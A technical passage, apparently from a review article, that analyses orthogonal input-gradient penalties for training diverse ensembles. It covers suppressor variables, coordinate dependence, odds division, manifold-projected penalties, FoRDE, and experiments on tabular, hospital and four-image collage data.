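Ross and colleagues train the models together instead of fixing the first, which makes the outcome here worse under a strong penalty. In the orthogonal pair of linear models with the lowest combined prediction loss, both models use both factors. One is close to $z_1 + z_2$ and is 92% accurate, and the other is close to $3z_2 - 2z_1$ and is 61% accurate.

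The first model's gradient includes $x_2$ because $x_1$ contains an unwanted $-z_2$, and adding $x_2$ cancels it. Statisticians call an input a suppressor variable if it helps only through such cancellation. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) describe a case where $x_1$ is the label plus a distractor and $x_2$ is the distractor alone. Here $x_2$ alone carries no information about the label, but $x_1 - x_2$ equals the label exactly, so the ideal model's gradient is $(1, -1)$. They also analysed a noisier version and found that most of the explanation methods they studied, including the plain gradient, assigned importance to the suppressor.

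Lighting could have a similar effect in photographs. The brightness of a pixel on a bird depends on both the plumage and the light, and on a logarithmic scale it is the sum of the two contributions. One model could estimate the plumage by subtracting the brightness of a nearby patch of background, while another estimates the light from the same patch. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the log brightnesses of the bird's pixel and the patch, the models' gradients are $(1, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$. The squared cosine is again 0.5. The dot product is −1, so a penalty on the dot product itself would reward the pair, but only because of a minus sign that is unrelated to whether the factors differ.

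### The two propositions

In the full counterexample, $Z_1$ has $k$ entries and $Z_2$ has $m$, with $m < k$. Within each class the entries are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the means are $y\mu_1$ and $y\mu_2$. The input has two parts:

$$X_1 = g\left(Z_1 - \begin{pmatrix} Z_2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\right), \qquad X_2 = Z_2$$

Here $g$ can be any smooth function with a smooth inverse. Write $\bar\mu_1$ for the first $m$ entries of $\mu_1$.

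Proposition 6 concerns the best possible classifier based on $Z_1$ and the best possible one based on $Z_2$. The expected dot product of their input gradients is zero if and only if

$$\bar\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2 = 0$$

The reason is the same as in the simplified case. Changing $X_2$ while holding $X_1$ fixed changes $Z_2$ and shifts the first $m$ entries of $Z_1$ by the same amount. The two classifiers respond to that change in proportion to $\mu_2$ and $\bar\mu_1$. The factors are independent given the label for any means, so the condition for orthogonality is unrelated to whether the features differ.

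Proposition 7 adds a third classifier, which uses only the first $m$ entries of $Z_1$. If $\bar\mu_1 = \mu_2$, it is exactly as accurate as the classifier based on $Z_2$. It would be a poor partner for the $Z_1$ classifier, since it uses part of the same factor. Let $G$ be the matrix of partial derivatives of $g^{-1}$, with a row for each input and a column for each entry of $Z_1$, and let $G_m$ be its first $m$ columns. According to the proposition, the squared-cosine penalty prefers this third classifier to the $Z_2$ classifier whenever

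$$\mu_1^\top G^\top G_m \bar\mu_1 < 0$$

Xu and colleagues give a numerical example with $k = 3$, $m = 2$, every mean equal to 1, and the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -3 & 3 \\ 1 & -1 & 5 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If this matrix is $G$, the gradients point in these directions:

| Classifier uses | Gradient direction | Squared cosine with the $Z_1$ classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All of $Z_1$ | $(2, 5, 1, 1, 1)$ | 1 |
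| Part of $Z_1$ | $(-1, 0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 |
| $Z_2$ | $(0, 0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 1/16 |

The expression in the condition is $(2, 5, 1) \cdot (-1, 0, 0) = -2$. The last two entries of the gradients contribute 2, so the dot product of the first two gradients is $-2 + 2 = 0$. The classifiers in the last two rows are both 92% accurate, so any positive $\lambda$ favours the one that reuses part of $Z_1$.

The paper, however, has $g^{-1}(x) = Mx$. With derivatives laid out as in the proof, the map's derivative matrix would then be the transpose of $M$. The expression would equal 104 instead of −2, and the squared cosine for the classifier that uses part of $Z_1$ would be 0.996. The example works if the map uses the transpose of $M$, so this looks like a slip in notation.

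The condition in Proposition 7 also needs a lower limit. If the expression is very negative, the gradients point in strongly opposed directions, which also raises the squared cosine. Doubling every entry of $G$ changes the expression from −2 to −8, which is still negative. But the squared cosine is then 0.049 for the classifier that uses part of $Z_1$ and 0.016 for the $Z_2$ classifier, so the $Z_2$ classifier now has the lower penalty. The proof holds as long as the expression stays above $-2\|\mu_2\|^2$, which is −4 here. The original example meets that limit, and one valid example is enough to show that the penalty can be lower for the wrong classifier.

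Doubling $G$ has the same effect as recording the first three inputs in units twice as large. Changing the units can therefore determine whether the penalty favours a new factor or part of the old one.

None of this shows that the effect is large in real images. A squared cosine of 1/16 is below 1/5, the average for two random directions in five dimensions. The effect should also be weak when each factor has its own pixels, as in the collages of four small images, because a model can then identify one factor without using the pixels of another.

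### Coordinates and independence

If the inputs in the simplified case were $z_1$ and $z_2$ themselves, the two models would have gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the penalty would be zero. This change of coordinates would not alter the information in the data or the models' predictions.

For any linear change of coordinates $x = Bu$, the gradient with respect to the new inputs $u$ is $B^\top \nabla f$, so the dot product becomes

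$$\nabla f^\top B B^\top \nabla g$$

Every orthogonal pair of gradients stays orthogonal only if $BB^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix. This condition allows rotations, reflections and rescaling all inputs equally, but not rescaling just one input or adding one input to another.

Any invertible change of coordinates preserves conditional independence, because the shape of a bird doesn't depend on how a file stores the photograph. Xu and colleagues also prove that the factors remain orthogonal random variables after applying a smooth, invertible function to each one, such as measuring size by area instead of diameter.

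The coordinates of the inputs matter here, not those of the weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that rewriting a network's weights without changing the function it computes leaves its input gradients unchanged.

For linear models and Gaussian data, the covariance-weighted product $a^\top S b$ from the two-pixel example solves the problem, since *CausalAdv* (2021) proves that the two outputs are independent when it is zero. In the simplified case, the covariance matrix within each class gives

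$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 0$$

This correctly treats $z_1$ and $z_2$ as different, but only if the covariance is computed within a class. Across the whole dataset, the two outputs have a correlation of 0.5 because both predict the label. Whitening, a common preprocessing step that transforms the inputs so that their covariance matrix is the identity, usually ignores the labels, so it would lower the squared cosine only from 0.5 to 0.25.

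Photographs are not Gaussian and image networks are not linear, so no single matrix is sure to work for them. The same uncertainty applies to the activations of trained networks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the evidence for one proposed dot product weakened when researchers noticed that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in high-dimensional spaces.

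### Dividing one classifier's odds by another's

Xu and colleagues propose a way to obtain the second model without comparing gradients. It starts from a classifier $w_1$ that uses only $Z_1$ and a full classifier $w_x$ that uses the whole input. The new classifier's probability for class $i$ is

$$w_2(x)_i \propto \Pr(Y = i)\,\frac{w_x(x)_i}{w_1(x)_i}$$

When the classes are equally common, this amounts to dividing the full classifier's odds by the first classifier's odds. By Bayes' rule, a perfect classifier's odds equal the ratio of the input's probability density in one class to its density in the other. Because $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent given the label, that ratio is the product of the ratios for $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Dividing by the ratio for $Z_1$ leaves the ratio for $Z_2$. Changing coordinates multiplies the densities in both classes by the same amount, which cancels in the ratio.

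In the simplified case, the full classifier's log-odds are $2(x_1 + 2x_2)$ and the first classifier's are $2(x_1 + x_2)$. Subtracting gives $2x_2$, or $2z_2$, which is the model that training with the penalty missed. The method has no $\lambda$ to tune and doesn't require identifying $Z_2$ in advance.

The method requires a first classifier that uses only $Z_1$ and gives accurate probabilities. For their image experiments, Xu and colleagues got one by building a dataset in which only $Z_1$ predicted the class, or by training on several datasets across which only the relationship between $Z_1$ and the class stayed the same. People who use an orthogonality penalty usually have neither kind of data.

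The full classifier must also use every feature, which simplicity bias may prevent. If it relies only on $Z_1$, the two sets of odds cancel, and in a balanced two-class task every input gets a probability of 50%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest training the full classifier with the methods of Ross and colleagues or Teney and colleagues, which would reintroduce the gradient penalty.

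Every input must also be possible in every class. The datasets that motivated the penalty often violate this condition. In Shah and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle images, either half determines the label, so perfect classifiers based on the digit, the vehicle or both would all give the correct label a probability of 1. The ratio of their odds would then be infinity divided by infinity. Real networks give large but finite odds, whose ratio may reflect little more than how overconfident each network is.

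The remaining assumption is that the factors are independent given the label. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, had derived the same identity for language tasks and tested what happens when this assumption fails. They trained a model so that its probabilities, multiplied by those of a classifier that used only a known shortcut, predicted the label. The model classified pairs of sentences into three classes, and the shortcut was an extra token that hinted at the answer. In 80% of the examples the hint was right nine times out of ten. In the rest it was random, and a second token indicated whether the hint was random.

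When the second token marked the hint as random, the trained model gave the hinted class an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would have given it 33%. The trained model had learned to subtract the shortcut classifier's contribution. A version that learned how much weight to give the shortcut classifier on each example gave the hinted class 34.5%.

Where the assumptions roughly hold, dividing the odds can work well. Xu and colleagues trained networks to turn images from one group into images from another. Most images in the first group showed a red digit on a green background, and most in the second showed a blue digit on a brown one. Both groups included exceptions, so every combination of colours could occur in either. The aim was to change only the digit's colour. A standard method kept the original background in 14.3% of the images. Adding the new classifier raised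 this to 100% with a specially built dataset for $w_1$, and to between 91.1% and 98.0% without one. On photographs of faces, the aim was to change the apparent gender but keep the hair colour. The share that kept it rose from 16.8% to 57.4% with the specially built dataset.

They also took a classifier that predicted people's income and divided out one based only on gender. In theory, the resulting predictions should not depend on gender among people with the same true income label. A measure of that dependence fell from 0.20 to 0.12, while accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.6%. The remaining dependence may mean that gender and the other variables are related even among people with the same label, although errors in the trained classifier could also explain it.

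Another option is to penalise conditional dependence directly while training an ensemble. *DICE* (2021) trains an extra network to tell whether two members' features came from the same input or from two different inputs of the same class. If the network can do this, the members share information beyond the label, and training pushes them to remove it. This would penalise the two models that read neighbouring pixels of the same sky, since the sky's brightness varies from one bird photograph to the next. It would miss them if all bird photographs had an identical sky and all the others had some other identical background, because both models' outputs would then be constant within each class and therefore conditionally independent.

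## Limiting the penalty to directions in which the data vary

Two models can have orthogonal gradients only because they respond differently to changes that never occur in real inputs. One remedy is to leave those changes out of the comparison, and another is to train the models not to respond to them.

Ordinary training does not remove a network's responses to directions in which the data do not vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data in a flat subspace, can keep a large gradient at right angles to that subspace. This gradient is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions.

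In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a trained network's gradient lies along the data manifold. They used a generative network to produce each image of a handwritten digit from ten numbers, so the images lay on a ten-dimensional manifold in the 1,024-dimensional pixel space. This let them compute the manifold's tangent space at each image, which contains the directions in which a very short step stays on the manifold. They divided the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space by the length of the gradient. This ratio would be about $\sqrt{10/1024}$, or 0.1, for a random vector, and it averaged 0.31 for a standard network's gradients.

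Only about $0.31^2$, or 10%, of that network's squared gradient length was therefore along the manifold. If two such networks had identical gradients along the manifold and unrelated gradients off it, the cosine between their full gradients would be about 0.1 and the squared cosine about 0.01. An orthogonality penalty would then have almost nothing to reduce, even though the networks would respond identically to every small natural change.

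### Projecting the gradients

Ross and colleagues recognised this problem and gave a remedy in their appendix. Let $J(x)$ be a matrix whose columns are tangent vectors of the manifold at $x$. Multiplying a gradient by $J$ gives the rate at which the output changes along each tangent vector, and the penalty compares only these rates:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos^2\left(J(x)^\top \nabla f(x),\; J(x)^\top \nabla g(x)\right)\right]$$

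In the earlier example where every data point has $x_2 = 0$, the models had gradients $(1, c)$ and $(1, -1/c)$. The only tangent vector is $(1, 0)$, so both gradients reduce to the single number 1. The squared cosine rises from 0 to 1, which is correct for two models that make identical predictions.

Ross and colleagues demonstrated the method on a curved two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space, generated by a random neural network. Because they had made the surface, they knew its tangent vectors and could flatten it to compare decision boundaries. On the flattened surface, two models trained with the ordinary squared-cosine penalty had only slightly different boundaries, while two trained with the projected penalty had boundaries that were as different as possible. The evidence is a picture of one artificial dataset, but it shows that trained models can satisfy the ordinary penalty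 by using a single unused dimension.

The formula does not specify which tangent vectors to use, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the tangent space is a plane and two gradients reduce to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ when the tangent vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Replacing the second tangent vector with the sum of the two changes the reduced gradients to $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their squared cosine from 0 to 0.5. Requiring perpendicular vectors of length 1 removes this ambiguity, but it also makes distance in pixel space the standard for comparing directions.

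Anders and colleagues proposed the same projection to stop people from disguising a classifier's gradients. In the loan example, the gradients of the original classifier, $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, and its orthogonal copy, $(0.9, -8.1, 20.5)$, both project to about $(0.9, 0.09, 0.03)$, so gender has the largest weight in both.

Nobody knows the tangent vectors of real photographs, so Anders and colleagues estimated them. For handwritten digits and images of clothing, they took each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat surface through them. Small colour photographs were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and then reconstructs it, and used the directions in which the reconstruction changed most as the numbers changed. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, and they expected larger photographs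 to be difficult and take a lot of computation.

They also trained networks to disguise their projected gradients, which worked much less well than disguising ordinary gradients. This is encouraging for projected orthogonality penalties.

### A loss for gradients that leave the manifold

Teney and colleagues tried the projected penalty in early experiments with small nonlinear networks, and it failed completely. They blame the difficulty of optimising independence under such a strict constraint. Their follow-up paper therefore keeps the squared cosine of the full gradients and adds a second loss, the squared distance between each gradient and its projection onto the manifold:

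$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}} = \left\|\text{proj}(x, \nabla f(x)) - \nabla f(x)\right\|^2$$

The total loss for $M$ models at a training point $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(f_m) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{indep}}}{M^2}\sum_{m,\ell}\cos^2(\nabla f_m, \nabla f_\ell) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{manifold}}}{M}\sum_m \mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}}(f_m)$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the two values of $\lambda$ set the strength of the other terms.

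With an exact projection, the new loss penalizes the off-manifold shortcut. Two models that agree on the manifold have the same tangent part $t$, so their gradients can be orthogonal only if the dot product of their off-manifold parts is $-\|t\|^2$. Their manifold losses then add up to at least $2\|t\|^2$. The shortcut remains possible if $\lambda_{\text{manifold}}$ is too small. The penalty is also smaller where gradients are short, because halving a whole gradient cuts its manifold loss to a quarter without changing any cosine.

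Teney and colleagues compute the projection with either of two models of the data. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and the projection keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the first few. PCA can represent only a flat manifold, but a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the compressed numbers during training, can represent a curved one. To project a gradient at an image with the autoencoder, Teney and colleagues pass the gradient through its layers as if it were a tiny change to that image. The output is the resulting change in the reconstruction, which should match the original change if that change is natural.

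The conference version of the paper sets out the full procedure:

1. Estimate the manifold's dimension from unlabelled images, using distances between nearest neighbours, and train that many models.
2. Fit the PCA or the autoencoder to the same images.
3. Train all the models in parallel with the three-part loss.
4. For each training image, assign every pixel to the model whose gradient is largest there.
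5. Optionally, switch off the two extra losses and train each model further on images that show only its own pixels. Values from other images replace the rest.

Fine-tuning, the last step, lets the models become more accurate without going back to using the same feature. Retraining new models from scratch on the masked images gave very similar results, so the masks alone preserve most of what the models learned in the earlier training. The masks make a strong assumption about features by assigning each pixel to exactly one model. This suits objects in separate parts of an image but not the colour and shape of the same object. Feature leakage could also make the masks keep the wrong pixels.

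After fine-tuning, an optional step combines the two models that score best on labelled out-of-distribution data by training a new model on the pixels they use. This step repeats as long as accuracy improves, usually two or three times.

Projection did work when Teney and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from a frozen extractor. A linear classifier's gradient is the same at every point, which may explain why the optimisation was easier. Projection also removes the need to choose $\lambda_{\text{manifold}}$. However, it ignores the off-manifold part of the gradient instead of shrinking it as the added loss does, so the classifier may still respond to an unnatural pattern. This matters if a new camera or microscope introduces such a pattern.

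### How many models the manifold allows

If nonzero gradients all lie in a $d$-dimensional tangent space, at most $d$ of them can be orthogonal to each other. For the collages of four small images, Teney and colleagues estimated the dimension at about 23.8. Their method worked well with 4 to 24 models but less well with more, and they take this as confirmation of the limit.

The limit is less sharp for a penalty than for exact orthogonality. For example, 48 gradients in 24 dimensions can form two sets of 24 perpendicular directions. The squared cosines between any one gradient and the 24 in the other set add up to 1, so the average squared cosine over all pairs of different gradients is only 1/47, or about 0.02. This could easily be too small for a penalty to prevent, so the decline beyond 24 models may have other causes, such as a shortage of features that predict the label.

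The limit is also a count of directions of variation, not of features that a person could name. The collages have four component images and about 24 directions, an average of six directions per image. If eight models each use one component image, at least two must use the same one. Teney and colleagues found that features became finer-grained as they trained more models.

### Repulsion weighted by variance

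Trinh and colleagues do not exclude any direction. Their method, First-order Repulsive Deep Ensemble (FoRDE), pushes networks' gradients apart most strongly in the directions where the training data vary most. For two gradients $s$ and $s'$, already scaled to length 1, the kernel it reduces is

$$\kappa(s, s') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2h}\sum_i \lambda_i \left(u_i \cdot s - u_i \cdot s'\right)^2\right)$$

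where $u_i$ is the $i$-th principal component of the training data and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it. Training continually resets $h$ according to the median distance between the networks, so that the kernel stays in a useful range.

The weighted sum is the variance, across the training data, of the difference between the linear models $s \cdot x$ and $s' \cdot x$, so it measures how differently the two models respond to typical variation. In the example with two neighbouring pixels that carry the same signal, the weighted squared distance between the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ is 0.02. The weighted squared distance between a model of the signal, with gradient $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and a model of the noise, with gradient $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, is 2.02. Without the weights, both squared distances are 2. The weighted distance correctly shows that the first pair are nearly the same model.

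Trinh and colleagues trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes respectively. They tested the ensembles on clean images and on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
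|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts only | 96.3% | 78.1% | 81.8% | 54.3% |
| Squared-cosine penalty | 96.4% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 54.4% |
| FoRDE, equal weights | 96.3% | 78.0% | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| FoRDE, variance weights | 96.1% | 80.5% | 81.4% | 56.1% |
| FoRDE, mixture of the two | 96.4% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 55.3% |

The squared-cosine penalty made almost no difference, as expected if the gradients of image networks are already close to orthogonal. Repulsion with equal weights did not help on corrupted images either. Only the variance weights improved results on those images, by about two points, but they lowered results on clean images by 0.2 to 0.4 points. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the gain on corrupted images was only 0.4 points (32.2% against 31.8%).

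The gain may come from making every network rely on high-variance directions, which many corruptions disturb less, rather than from making the networks differ. Trinh and colleagues tested a related explanation by training ordinary ensembles with a prior that favors first-layer weights along high-variance directions. This raised accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 78.1% to only 78.7%, compared with 80.5% for FoRDE. The result makes it more likely that repulsion contributes, but the prior acts only on the first layer and may be a weaker way of producing the same preference. None of these tests shows which features the networks used.

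Each FoRDE network also takes about three times as long to train as an ordinary one. On corrupted images, ten FoRDE networks did at least as well as 30 ordinary ones by a measure that also takes confidence into account. Training the two ensembles takes about the same total time, but the FoRDE ensemble has to run only ten networks for each prediction.

Some newer work still compares gradients in all input directions. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026), Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, including Teney and Abbasnejad, adapt several copies of a trained network to unlabelled test images by making their predictions more confident. To keep the copies different, they penalise positive dot products between the input gradients of this confidence loss, with no manifold term. (Their printed formula has a minus sign that would reward alignment, which is probably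 a slip.) They report that this penalty stabilised adaptation more than the other kinds of diversity they tried.

### Whether gradients along the manifold explain more

Bordt and colleagues propose that a gradient-based explanation is more structured and informative the more of it lies in the tangent space of the data manifold. If gradients along the manifold show more clearly what a model uses, restricting gradients to the manifold would strengthen the first premise of the argument for orthogonality.

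They tested this by asking people to compare pairs of maps. In 600 comparisons on digits, people chose the part of a map along the manifold as more structured 580 times and the part at right angles to the manifold 0 times. When both maps were complete explanations of the same image, people chose the one with more of its length along the manifold 315 times and the other 143 times. On small photographs, people judged which map better highlighted the object, choosing maps made by multiplying the gradient by the pixel values 217 times and plain gradients 36 times.

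The photograph result is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because multiplying by the pixel values can copy the object's outline into the map regardless of what the network uses. The digit results are clearer, but they concern whether a map looks structured, not whether it is correct. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector from the tangent space, which is unrelated to the model, looks structured. They therefore consider alignment with the manifold necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

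High accuracy does not by itself align a classifier's gradients with the data manifold. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier can label every test point correctly while its gradients lie along the manifold for nearly half the data and at right angles to it for nearly half. In their digit experiment, alignment started at the chance level, rose early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall and gave a final alignment score of 0.68, compared with 0.31 without it.

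Srinivas and Bordt found that penalties on gradient length and training with random noise can also make networks less sensitive off the manifold than on it. The manifold loss of Teney and colleagues is designed to do this directly. It should remove the isolated pixel patterns that made their earlier models look different, and it did so in the collages. The gradients there changed from scattered pixels to whole regions of the image, although the networks had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours.

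### Natural directions that mix factors

A direction can lie on the manifold and still change several latent factors at once. In the two-input example based on *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, the inputs were $x_1 = z_1 - z_2$ and $x_2 = z_2$. The data filled the whole plane, so every direction is a tangent direction and projection leaves the gradients unchanged. The input gradients of the models that compute $z_1$ and $z_2$ still have a squared cosine of 0.5, and the manifold loss is zero for both models and for any mixture of them.

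The gradients of two models that share a factor can also stay orthogonal after projection. This can happen with the two models that each read one half of a digit, because people's strokes vary and a change to either half alone may lie on the manifold.

The result also depends on how much variance a direction needs for PCA to keep it. In the example with two neighbouring pixels, noise makes the data vary slightly across the diagonal. The two models' gradients look orthogonal if PCA keeps both directions, but their squared cosine is 1 if it keeps only the first, which holds 99.5% of the variance. Keeping only the first is right here, but the same cut-off would discard a faint feature that matters, such as a subtle texture in a medical image. For the collages, Teney and colleagues kept 24 components, which held about 85% of the variance.

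### Which data define the manifold

The training data alone may define the wrong manifold. Suppose one input measures the object and another measures the background, and both equal 1 in every training image of one class and −1 in every training image of the other. The data then lie on the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$. A model that uses only the object input has gradient $(1, 0)$ and a model that uses only the background input has gradient $(0, 1)$, but both gradients project to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so the projected penalty treats the models as identical. Each also has a manifold loss of 0.5, while a model that uses both inputs equally has a loss of 0, so the restriction would discourage the two models that the researcher wants.

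Adding unlabelled images in which objects appear against other backgrounds would fix this, because the data would then vary in both directions. Real training sets are less extreme, since objects and backgrounds also vary within each class, but the data may still not vary in the direction that changes only the object's class.

Methods that estimate the tangent space from nearby images have a related problem when the classes are far apart. If $x_1$ is always 1 or −1 and $x_2$ varies freely, the data lie on two separate lines and the only tangent direction is $x_2$. A model that uses only $x_1$, the input that predicts the label, has its entire gradient off the manifold. PCA avoids this because it measures variance over the whole dataset, including the difference between the classes.

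Teney and colleagues recommend fitting the manifold to unlabelled data of the kind expected at test time. For the collages, they used the training and test images together, which covered every combination of the four component images. Even without labels, the test images showed that the four parts can vary separately, which the training labels did not. A comparison with methods that used only the training images is therefore uneven, and a user without images from the new setting cannot expect the same benefit.

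## Experiments in which the available features are known

When the features in a dataset have names, such as the columns of a medical table or the pictures in a collage, researchers can describe in words what each model has learned. This is easiest with only two inputs. Ross and colleagues made several two-input datasets with gaps between the training points, so that more than one boundary could separate the classes perfectly. Networks with different random starts learned almost identical boundaries. With the squared-cosine penalty, pairs of networks learned clearly different boundaries, and a strong penalty put the boundaries at right angles.

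They also tried negative correlation learning, an older method that penalises models for making similar predictions on the training data. A weak penalty changed nothing, and a strong one left one of the two networks doing no better than chance. A carefully chosen intermediate penalty moved the boundaries among the training points but not in the gaps. Two models that disagree about a training point can't both be right, so this method increases diversity by reducing accuracy. A gradient penalty avoids this trade-off when more than one boundary fits the training data.

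### Tables of data

In real data, nobody knows in advance how many features predict the label. Ross and colleagues trained ensembles on five standard tabular datasets, which describe mushrooms, radar returns from the ionosphere, sonar echoes, heart scans and electricity prices. The table shows results for ensembles trained on central points and tested on outlying ones. It gives the AUC, the chance that an ensemble ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, and, in the last two columns, the average correlation between two networks' errors.

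| Dataset | AUC, random starts only | AUC, squared-cosine penalty | AUC, best of four other methods | Error correlation, random starts only | Error correlation, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Heart scans | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.4 |

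The penalty made the errors much less similar on all five datasets, but it raised the AUC substantially on only two. The largest gain on ordinary random test data was from 0.95 to 0.98, again on ionosphere. The method therefore helps most when the test data lie outside the range of the training data, where networks with different random starts all extrapolate the same way.

Ross and colleagues used some of the outlying points to choose the number of networks and the penalty's weight $\lambda$, which a user without such points could not do. They also tried 80 settings for the penalty but only five for ordinary ensembles. This difference is unlikely to explain the gains, because two other methods also had 80 settings and scored lower on both datasets.

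In models trained without the penalty, the squared cosine between gradients was often close to the correlation between errors. Ross and colleagues suggest that the squared cosine may itself be a useful measure of diversity. With the penalty, it rounded to 0 on all five datasets, although the errors were still correlated.

These scores also do not show which columns each network used, and a column is not always a separate feature. The mushroom table records each mushroom's odour. Ross and colleagues gave every category its own column, so "foul" and "almond" became separate inputs. Two networks could have orthogonal gradients because one responds to "foul" and the other to "almond", although both use odour.

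They also predicted which hospital patients would die, using laboratory results, vital signs and basic information such as age. With about a million records, ensembles had an AUC of 0.750 with or without the penalty, and validation selected the weakest penalty tested. With only 1,000 records, the penalty raised the AUC from 0.684 to 0.711, compared with 0.697 for negative correlation learning, the next best method. A smaller sample is consistent with more decision boundaries, so the models in an ensemble can differ in more ways.

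The gain with 1,000 records may have come from estimating the same relationships better rather than finding new ones. When Ross and colleagues averaged the gradients of the penalised networks, the result resembled the gradients of an ordinary network trained on all the records. Individual networks also became less accurate as the penalty grew stronger, which matters little in an ensemble but is a serious drawback for anyone who has to choose a single model.

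### Two kidney markers

Doctors know what the columns in the hospital data mean, which also allowed a test that the other tables did not. Ordinary networks linked greater age and more urea nitrogen in the blood to a higher risk of death, and greater weight and urine output to a lower risk. They also linked more creatinine to a somewhat lower risk. This confused the two intensive-care clinicians who discussed the models with Ross and colleagues, because high creatinine, like high urea nitrogen, is a sign of kidney failure.

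When Ross and colleagues trained two networks with the penalty, one linked higher creatinine to higher risk, as the clinicians expected. The two networks roughly divided the other main inputs between them. Comparing the networks showed that creatinine overlaps with urea nitrogen and urine output as a sign of organ failure. The researchers count this among the main insights from their discussions with the clinicians.

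The ordinary networks were not necessarily wrong. A gradient entry for creatinine describes how the network's output changes when creatinine rises and urea nitrogen stays the same. Muscle produces creatinine, so a patient with more of it than expected from their urea nitrogen may have more muscle, which could go with a lower risk. A network that barely uses urea nitrogen has to get its information about the kidneys from creatinine, so the sign of the entry changes.

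Whether urea nitrogen and creatinine are two features or one depends on the list of latent factors. Failing kidneys raise both. If "kidney function" is a factor on the list, replacing it with another patient's value changes both markers, so a network that uses one marker shares a feature with a network that uses the other. But each marker also has its own causes. Dehydration or a high-protein diet can raise urea nitrogen, and creatinine varies with muscle mass.

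This example has the same structure as the one with two neighbouring pixels, except that the causes of the "noise" in each input are identified. Suppose that, after standardising, kidney function accounts for 70% of the variance of each marker and the other causes are independent. If one model output the first marker and another output the second, their gradients would be orthogonal and their outputs would have a correlation of 0.7.

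The models are useful alternatives for a hospital that sometimes lacks one of the two test results, but they would be poor ones if the hospital began to give dialysis earlier. Dialysis removes both substances from the blood without repairing the kidneys, so both models would underestimate the risk for the same patients. The clinicians' reaction is good evidence that separated models can help people understand a dataset. But it comes from a conversation with two people, who recognised an overlap between the inputs rather than two unrelated features.

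### Collages of four pictures

What counts as a feature is clearer in the collages of four small images. The digit and the house number are each 0 or 1, the clothing is a pullover or a coat, and the vehicle is a car or a truck. Teney and colleagues made 51,200 training collages and four test sets of 10,240 collages each. In each test set, a different image, or tile, is the only one that predicts the label. They converted the collages to greyscale and shrank them to a quarter of their width and height, which left 16 × 16 pixels, or 8 × 8 for each tile.

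Their first paper used the dot-product penalty. For each test set, the table gives the accuracy of the best model in the collection (oracle selection), averaged over five runs. The top row gives the accuracy of the same kind of network when only that tile predicts the label in training.

| First paper | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one tile predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% | 83.9% |
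| Standard training, 32 models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% | 62.7% |
| Dot product, 8 models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 73.7% |
| Dot product, 16 models | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% | 72.9% |
| Dot product, 32 models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% | 76.9% |
| Dot product, 64 models | 95.5% | 80.9% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 77.0% |
| Dot product, 96 models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% | 78.5% |

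Every collection trained with the penalty has an average above 68.75%, the limit for a single model, so each contains models that use different tiles. The results vary widely between runs. The house-number score for 16 models has a standard deviation of 10.3 points, and Teney and colleagues attribute the drop from 8 to 16 models to noise.

More direct evidence comes from testing each of the best models on all four test sets. These are the results for collections of 32:

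| Best model for | Digit test | House-number test | Clothing test | Vehicle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 95.4% | 49.6% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| House number | 51.0% | 79.3% | 52.2% | 51.4% |
| Clothing | 50.6% | 50.4% | 69.0% | 52.6% |
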